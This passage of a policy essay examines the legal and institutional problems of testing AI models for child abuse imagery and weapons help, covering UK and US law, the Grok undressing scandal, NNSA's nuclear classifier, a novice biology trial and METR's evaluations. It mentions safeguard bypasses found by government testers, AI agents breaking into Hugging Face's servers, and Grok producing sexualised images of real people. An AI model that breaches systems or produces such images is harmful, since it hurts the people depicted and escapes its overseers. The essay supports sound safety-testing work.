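The government said it wanted the power to fine testers because the material is sensitive and the underlying crimes are grave, but it was also exploring other ways to manage the risk. The Act does not settle whether a tester who breaks a condition would also lose the defence. Suppose Fernhill had to delete its images within 30 days and an employee kept them for 31. A fine would be a reasonable penalty, but if the breach also removed her defence, she could face prosecution for possessing CSAM. A sensible charity would want this settled in the regulations before any of its staff began testing.

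Fees might also discourage a small charity whose donors expect it to spend their money on children, though a large technology company would barely notice the cost.

Even detailed conditions would leave Fernhill with hard decisions, such as how many illegal images to generate. One image proves that a generator's safeguards can fail, and a security researcher would normally stop there. To find out how often the safeguards fail, or whether this year's version is safer than last year's, Fernhill would have to generate many more. A condition could cap the number, but the minister's officials will probably know less than the testers about how many are enough.

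### A defence that nobody can use yet

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed, but they only gave the minister a power to act. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packageable things* listed four sets of regulations in August, all about lists of people barred from police work. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* shows another set from 22 October, about "trusted flaggers" who report intimate images. None of these concerns technology testing, so it appears that, as of late October, the defence did not exist and nobody could hold an authorisation.

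The minister must also consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about any provisions that their own legislatures could have made, which may explain part of the delay.

The offence of possessing a generator was not in force in late August either. According to the UK government, the Secretary of State chooses when it starts in England and Wales, while ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland set the dates for their own versions. Until then, Fernhill is in much the same position as before the Act, with the older image offences still in force. It would be unfortunate if the new offence took effect before the testing regulations, because organisations that examine these tools would face an extra offence without the defence meant to accompany it.

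Child protection groups mostly welcomed the plan when ministers announced it in November 2025. In *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Greenberg quotes Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, as saying the change "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The foundation is a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The children's charity NSPCC wanted developers to have a duty to carry out the testing, and some peers pressed for one during the Lords debates.

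They had identified a real weakness, because section 111 lets approved organisations test but does not require anyone to. A developer that would rather not know how its model behaves can choose not to apply. But a duty to test would have to be specific to be much use, because a developer told only to "test for CSAM" might run the ingredient test, record the result and change nothing.

Ministers have since moved towards less direct pressure. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* reports that in February 2026 the government promised to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. Those duties did not clearly cover chatbots that operate independently of a social network or search engine. A company that must keep illegal images off its service has good reason to check whether its model makes them, even if no law requires it to test.

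### Federal law in the United States

American law is more complicated because the First Amendment protects some images that British law bans. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* that using a computer to turn a picture of a real, identifiable child into CSAM has been a federal crime for 30 years. Her paper *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* explains that the Constitution does protect images of children who do not exist, unless the images are obscene.

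A separate federal statute prohibits producing, distributing or possessing obscene depictions of minors, including minors who do not exist. Courts treat a work as obscene if it appeals to "prurient interest" by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A tester might argue that an image made for a safety study has scientific value, but that defence would be risky because the test concerns the value of the work itself, not the reason someone requested it.

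A tester also could not easily stay on the protected side of these lines. She might ask for an invented child and get a face that closely resembles a real child in the training data. She would not know before the test what kind of image the model would produce, and might not know afterwards.

The federal statutes have no exception for research. They include a narrow defence for people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It was written for people who come across such material and applies only to possession, so a tester who deliberately makes images could not use it against the main charge of production.

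A recent appeal ruling has narrowed the law slightly. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly made hundreds of sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs on personal computers. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with sending such material to a child. They accepted that the images showed no actual child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed.

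On 25 August 2026, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of one charge against Anderegg; the other three remain. It held that two Supreme Court decisions required this result. In 1969 the Supreme Court recognised a right to possess obscene material in one's own home, and in 2002 it rejected the government's main reasons for banning images that involve no real child. Two of the three appeal judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court to reconsider the 2002 decision, because AI images are now almost impossible to distinguish from photographs.

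The ruling will help very few testers. Pfefferkorn told MoLawyers Media, as El Espectador's *¿Por qué?* reports, that it protects possession at home but does not cover producing an image, downloading it from someone else or taking it out of the house. It therefore would not protect possession in a charity's office, and a hobbyist who tested a model at home could be prosecuted for making an image that he had a right to keep. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, adds that Britain has no comparable constitutional protection, so Fernhill could not make even this argument there.

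By August 2025, 45 US states had also passed laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, more than half of them in 2024 and 2025. Arkansas's law has an exception for testing. This may protect testers from prosecution by Arkansas, but it cannot protect them from prosecution under federal law or the laws of other states.

### Grok and the proposals that followed

The case for changing federal law became more urgent in January 2026. The previous year, xAI had released Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Users of the social network X then began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. According to The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes*, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited Internet Watch Foundation findings that the images included sexualised pictures of 11-year-olds. In mid-January xAI said it had stopped Grok from putting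 real people into revealing clothing in places where this was illegal. Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue.

Pfefferkorn had already been arguing that Congress should let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, a proposal described in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In January Pfefferkorn made the case again in the New York Times. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn says that companies should learn how people manipulate their models into producing illegal content, and then close the loopholes. But the law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers or properly distinguish them from malicious users, so companies are afraid to do this testing. Newser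 reports that in the article Pfefferkorn also called for immediate hearings in Congress and cited the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith hackers as a precedent.

The Justice Department could issue a similar policy for CSAM tests faster than Congress could pass a statute, but that policy would have the same gaps as the 2022 one. A company's lawyers might accept those gaps when employees are testing a clever prompt, but they would be much less willing to let employees make CSAM with only a policy to protect them. This is presumably why Pfefferkorn wants Congress to act.

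The Grok scandal is also weaker evidence for a safe harbour than it appears. xAI could have legally tested whether Grok would undress people by having consenting staff upload photographs of themselves. If Grok had complied, xAI would have had good reason to delay the release. The legal obstacle applied only to testing whether Grok would recognise a child in a photograph and refuse. A safe harbour would permit that test, but a careless company could still skip it.

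Congress first moved to protect victims. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act and sent it to the House. The bill would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, but it would not help testers.

OpenAI's plan, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), published in April, asks states to create a safe harbour for good-faith work against child exploitation, including safety research and red teaming. The safe harbour would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. The plan also asks federal policymakers for clear protections for "good-faith image-based red teaming". Two state attorneys general wrote supportive forewords, as did the head of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American reports of suspected CSAM.

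The plan might make matters worse for independent testers. OpenAI also wants state laws to cover attempts to create CSAM, including attempts made only by typing a prompt, so that prosecutors can act even when the safeguards work. One stated advantage is that prosecutors could step in when "offenders repeatedly test safeguards", but Fernhill also wants to test safeguards repeatedly. The plan recommends that companies watch for such repeated probing and report it where appropriate.

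OpenAI describes the safe harbour as protection for "providers", meaning the companies that run the services, and does not mention outside researchers. A state that adopted both recommendations as written could firmly protect OpenAI's staff while making it easier to prosecute an outsider, even if the model had refused all their requests. The state could avoid this by naming independent testers in the safe harbour.

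Congress does not appear to have passed a safe harbour for this testing. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill to prohibit child pornography made with AI, but by mid-June the bill had only been introduced. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* describes an earlier Senate bill that deals with abuse images in training data. Removing those images should make a model less able to produce new ones, but someone would still have to test whether it could.

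### The same charity in two countries

Suppose that Fernhill has a sister charity in Chicago, where the *Anderegg* ruling applies. Both want to test the same generator.

| What the charity does | Leeds, today | Leeds, if the minister authorises it | Chicago, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for the ingredients only | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Asks for an illegal image | A crime if the image appears, and perhaps an attempted one if it doesn't | Protected within the conditions | A crime if the image is obscene or shows a real child; attempts can count too |
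| Keeps the image as evidence | A crime, unless a defence applies | Protected if the conditions allow it | Probably a crime in an office |
| Sends it to the developer | Probably a crime | Protected if the conditions allow it | Probably a crime |

Today the two charities have almost the same options. Each can run the ingredient test and publish a result that its readers will struggle to interpret. Any further testing would put the staff who ran it, and any manager who approved it, at personal risk. Prosecutors in both countries might well decide that charging a child protection charity was not worth the trouble. But Fernhill could not promise a new employee that they would, and an investigation could end her career even if it led to no charge.

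Once the regulations exist, the tester in Leeds can apply for authorisation. Its legal risk would then come from the terms of the authorisation rather than the ordinary criminal law, and the Act allows only fines for breaking those terms. The charity in Chicago has no authority to apply to, and a developer that invited it to run the test might also risk prosecution.

The British authorisation would not fully protect Fernhill if the generator ran in the United States, because it does not bind American prosecutors. American platforms must also report apparent CSAM to NCMEC, and the developer's systems might detect Fernhill's images and report its account automatically. Fernhill could avoid much of this by testing a downloaded model on its own computers, but many popular generators cannot be downloaded. To test those, it would need the developer's cooperation and probably some understanding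 with the American authorities.

### Whether to protect only a company's own testers

Any safe harbour for this test must deal with people who pose as testers to obtain the images. Judging testers by their conduct afterwards, as Longpre and colleagues propose, would not work well here, because an impostor would have the images as soon as the test succeeded. Some check on testers' identities before they start seems justified.

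Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only the employees and contractors of the company whose model they are testing. The company knows who these people are and can check their backgrounds, supervise their work and keep the images on machines it controls. An anonymous user caught making CSAM could not claim the protection, because a court would only have to check whether the company had hired him. The rule would also be easy to write into a statute, and Congress might be more willing to pass something this narrow.

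The drawback is that companies would assess their own models without independent checks. If xAI had tested Grok under such a law and decided that the results were acceptable, nobody outside the company could lawfully have repeated the test. Parents and regulators would have had to trust xAI's account. A company that preferred not to test at all would benefit even more, since no outsider could lawfully produce a proper measurement that embarrassed it.

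The word "contractors" makes this a little less strict, because a company could hire Fernhill. But the company would choose the contractor, set the scope of the test and probably decide what Fernhill could publish. It might not hire a charity that expected to find something embarrassing.

The limit also excludes some of the worst tools. Tech Policy Press notes that many AI-made abuse images come from open-source models whose training data contained pictures of real abuse. Strangers alter and share these models, and often no company is responsible for the version in use. In those cases there is no company to employ or contract a tester, so nobody outside law enforcement could study the model without legal risk. The British Act is better designed here because it expressly allows tests of whether a tool was made or adapted for abuse, whoever made it.

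Britain's approach answers the impostor objection without giving the company control. A minister can investigate Fernhill's staff and premises as thoroughly as a developer could, and can withdraw the authorisation if Fernhill misuses it. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that very few testers will be authorised. A minister will be blamed for authorising a tester that later leaks images, but hardly anyone will notice the tests that never happened. Officials may therefore prefer a few large, familiar organisations to a small charity in Leeds.

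Congress could combine the two approaches by automatically protecting companies' employees and contractors, whose employers already have the means to supervise them, and letting the Justice Department name a small number of independent testers under conditions like those in the British Act. NCMEC, which already handles this material every day, would be an obvious candidate. This would keep out nearly all impostors and give the public at least one source of results other than the company selling the model.

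## Testing for help with biological and nuclear weapons

Fernhill could delete an illegal image once it had recorded that the generator made one, but if Hanna's chatbot correctly told her how to make a weapon, she would still know how after deleting the transcript, and her paper might lead other people to the same information. American law treats this problem very differently for nuclear and biological weapons. A nuclear weapon design can be legally secret as soon as somebody works it out. But a private person who questions a chatbot about biology probably breaks no law on biological weapons, so she can largely decide what to do with the answers.

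### Laws on dangerous knowledge

Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is "restricted data" as soon as it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains this "born secret" doctrine and argues that it may well apply to AI.

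Suppose Hanna asked about nuclear weapons instead of nerve agents, and the chatbot worked out something that only people at weapons laboratories are supposed to know. Her transcript could be restricted data, even though she had never seen a classified document. If she passed it on with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or help another country, she could go to prison for up to ten years. She would also struggle to check the answer, because a physicist without a security clearance might not know whether it was right, and one with a clearance would not be allowed to tell her.

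Courts have barely tested the doctrine. In 1979 the government won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the Act can silence someone who has never had access to secrets.

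Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. International conventions ban biological and chemical weapons, but they bind only governments. The federal laws that apply these bans to individuals prohibit making, acquiring or possessing the weapons themselves, and make exceptions for peaceful purposes. Other rules limit who may hold certain dangerous germs, but Hanna has none of these germs. It is also a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the pupil intends to use it for one.

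The Commerce Department's export controls restrict sending some technical information about dangerous germs and chemicals abroad, but they exclude information that is already public or that the sender intends to publish. If Hanna decides that the chatbot's worst answers are too dangerous to publish, the exclusion no longer covers them, and she could accidentally break the rules by sending them to a foreign co-author.

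The policy on dangerous life-science research depends mostly on federal funding. Under rules due to take effect on 6 May 2025, institutions that receive this money must review experiments that could make a germ more harmful or more contagious. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the rules within 120 days, but the office missed the deadline. Both the rules and the order are about laboratory work with germs, which does not include questioning a chatbot at home.

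British law comes closer to covering Hanna's work. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, people who collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist can go to prison for up to 15 years. They have a defence if they had a reasonable excuse, and since 2019 the Act has listed academic research as one. A hobbyist who saved the same answers would need a jury to accept an interest in AI safety as a reasonable excuse.

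According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who study how AI could help develop weapons may inadvertently violate weapons conventions or national security laws. The concern is greatest for "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. It is reasonable for studies in which volunteers would handle dangerous materials, but seems exaggerated for someone who only types questions about biology. That person is more likely to be stopped by the developer than by a prosecutor. In September 2026, Anthropic reported shutting down several possible attempts by scientists to use its model, Claude, for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

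### Nuclear tests that only cleared officials could judge

Anthropic could not easily have tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons by itself. Its staff would not have known which plausible answers were correct, and a successful test might have left restricted data on an ordinary computer. In April 2024 the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after America's nuclear weapons.

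The agency's specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been used in one before. Anthropic did not publish the findings, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

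After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier they could discuss publicly. The program separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA listed the signs that distinguish the two, at a classification level Anthropic's staff were allowed to read, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, they tested the classifier on invented conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300 test prompts.

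The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. For all three figures to be true, about three-quarters of the prompts must have been worrying. That leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3% or 4%. Since almost all real conversations are harmless, a rate like that would produce far more false alarms than real cases.

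The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations, because events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second check, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running.

The public therefore knows roughly how well the filter works, but has to trust NNSA and Anthropic on how much information about nuclear weapons Claude had to begin with. This arrangement relies little on the testers' own restraint, because cleared officials who reveal secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison. It would be hard to copy for biology, because biologists have published most of their knowledge, whereas governments have kept much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons inside a few laboratories since the 1940s.

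### A laboratory trial with harmless substitutes

Hanna's transcripts might show that a chatbot gives the right answers, but a beginner may still be unable to use them at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

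Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

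The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

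The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

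The models tested in the trial are now well out of date. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release.

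To keep the trial safe, the team had participants produce a virus that cannot normally reproduce by itself. This virus is generally simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens. Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that their products did not combine into something dangerous. Los Alamos National Laboratory made a similar choice in a study with OpenAI, where the task was to produce insulin using bacteria.

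Substitutes like these limit what the results can show. If novices fail with an easier virus, they would probably fail with a harder one too, but success with the easier virus would have been difficult to interpret. The trial also did not measure safeguards, because a request for help with a harmless virus gives a model little reason to refuse, and the models ran without the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

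An ethics board approved the study and a biosafety committee reviewed it. Under federal rules, ethics boards protect the people who take part in research and are told not to weigh the long-range effects of applying its findings. Biosafety committees are mainly concerned with accidents. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing, including whether the results might help an attacker, and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues apparently set up this board by choice. Two of the funders each had a representative on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body.

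Hong and colleagues made their registration documents, analysis plan and analysis code public. They also collected participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, but did not list these among the available materials. They had good reasons to withhold them, since the conversations could reveal private information and useful laboratory advice. The paper doesn't explain the omission or mention whether the advisory board asked for any cuts. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and connecting the separate steps.

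Harmless substitutes will not work for every question. The METR post argues that future trials should examine whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapon designs, and that this work will need more responsible oversight. A harmless substitute is much harder to find for a new design than for a familiar laboratory procedure.

### When biologists held back, and when governments stepped in

Biologists have relied before on voluntary arrangements like the trial's advisory board. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous organism. In July 1974 eleven prominent scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments.

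In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that riskier experiments needed stronger containment and that a few should not go ahead for the time being.

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. The field was small, many of its leaders had signed the letter, and a scientist who ignored it would have found it hard to publish the results unnoticed. The meeting was already planned, so researchers could see the purpose of the pause, and asking them to wait seven months was much easier than asking them to give up a line of work.

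Government enforcement followed quickly. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made compliance a condition of its grants. The next month, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while residents examined it. The city later passed its own ordinance.

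In 1977, soon after these rules were introduced, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin and used material that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

Asilomar is an imperfect precedent for weapons research because its organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. They were trying to prevent accidents, which nobody in the field wanted. The later dispute over bird flu research was about deliberate misuse of the results as well as accidents.

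In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They had finished the experiments and written their papers before the wider argument began. That December, an American government advisory board, whose advice was not binding, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work.

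In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year. The pause seems to have held, as at Asilomar. Few laboratories could do the work safely, and those that could knew one another and depended on public funding.

The pause did not settle what to do about the two finished papers. In March 2012 the advisory board reconsidered revised versions, and it supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One problem with removing the details was that nobody had a workable way to send them only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Leaving each author to decide would also have been risky, because one well-meaning author who underestimated the danger could have made the details public.

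The Dutch government, relying on a law written for other purposes, told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one, and both papers appeared in full that year. The American government introduced new reviews of risky research in 2012. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for some experiments on flu and related threats, and it lifted the pause in December 2017.

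Restraint worked well in both disputes for delaying experiments, but less well once a researcher had a result and wanted to publish it. AI testers often start in Fouchier's position, already holding a dangerous result, because a test can produce one in a single answer. Far more people can also run such tests, since questioning a chatbot takes no laboratory, grant or institution.

### Government testing behind closed doors

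Governments can now test AI models for dangerous knowledge without relying on people like Hanna. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for this testing. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

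NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the officials can evaluate models before and after release, and that they had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models the public had never seen. Developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, with help from specialists across government.

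This would remove most of Hanna's legal problems, because the developer authorises the access and the government can lawfully handle secret answers. But the agreements don't cover independent researchers, and NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations without their results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests leading models before release. It depends on agreements with developers and has no power to demand a model. It publishes some of its findings, often without naming the model. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, but needed more than seven hours for another model released six months later. These figures show an improvement without helping anyone to repeat the attack.

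The White House has been more secretive. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking several agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), a classified set of tests measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is capable enough to qualify. The developer of a qualifying model can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer doesn't have to take part, wait the full 30 days or get approval to release the model.

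The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check what the officials found.

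The framework focuses on hacking, so publishing it might reveal little about tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons. A separate White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, mentions biosecurity and chemical threats. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary promise to adopt safety policies, including internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

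Critics object to the framework's secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework's release. Tim Harper, who works for the group, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right also wants the framework published, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Secrecy gives large companies that have read the rules an advantage, because they can prepare while smaller competitors have to guess.

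A columnist at Semafor accepts that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But the columnist argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. On this view, the framework is useful mainly because it gives officials an early look at new abilities, including some that could help people attack or defend computer systems. The government would want to keep that information private anyway.

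This is a good reason to keep the test questions and detailed results secret. Developers could train their models to pass published questions, and in a nuclear or biological test the answer key might be dangerous. It is a much weaker reason to hide which companies took part, what subjects the officials tested or what happens when a model does worryingly well. Anthropic published its nuclear classifier's error rates without revealing NNSA's secrets. The White House could probably release a similar amount about its own tests, starting with the rules that the largest companies have already seen.

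## Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Suppose the chatbot's developer hears about Hanna's nerve agent study and offers her a contract. Most of her legal risk disappears because the company has authorised her testing, and she gets far better access than any subscriber. In return, she agrees to keep what she learns confidential and to show the company her report first. She would also like the company to hire her again next year. Under this contract, she is more likely to say too little about what she finds than to go too far in her testing, which was the main worry until now.

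### What an evaluation contract settles

There is no standard contract for this work, so each contract has to settle what the tester may see, how long she has, what the company gives her in return, what she must keep secret, and what the company may do to her report.

Companies can give evaluators very deep access. In early 2026 the non-profit METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave it access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish. They had no editorial control, according to METR's own summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

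METR also sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and offered them a "silent exit", which presumably meant that a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. This makes it easier for a nervous company to take part, but readers cannot know whether a company with worse results silently dropped out.

Time matters as much as access. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, the plan was for the researchers to spend two days at the company. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports that the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their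 report on less complete transcripts.

Evaluators also promise to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the work.

Publication is the hardest part of the contract to agree on. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic's position had begun to soften by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its work with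 evaluators, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but employees will probably be less frank with evaluators when a colleague is in the room, and an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

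On 15 October Anthropic announced a compromise with three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None |
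| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware and office space, and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

SecureBio is in a more delicate position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has to approve the review, and will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. That gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, though it may well write exactly what it would have written anyway.

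### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest published assessment of a single company, released on 5 November 2026, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. If each model helps to build a better one, people who work on safeguards may have less and less time.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's time, and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power and its employees' use of AI, but it could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR neither asked for nor got the chance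 to try the unreleased models itself. The work was therefore closer to a financial audit than to red teaming.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier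 work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it was very unsure of that number. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR sensibly gave these answers little weight, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration.

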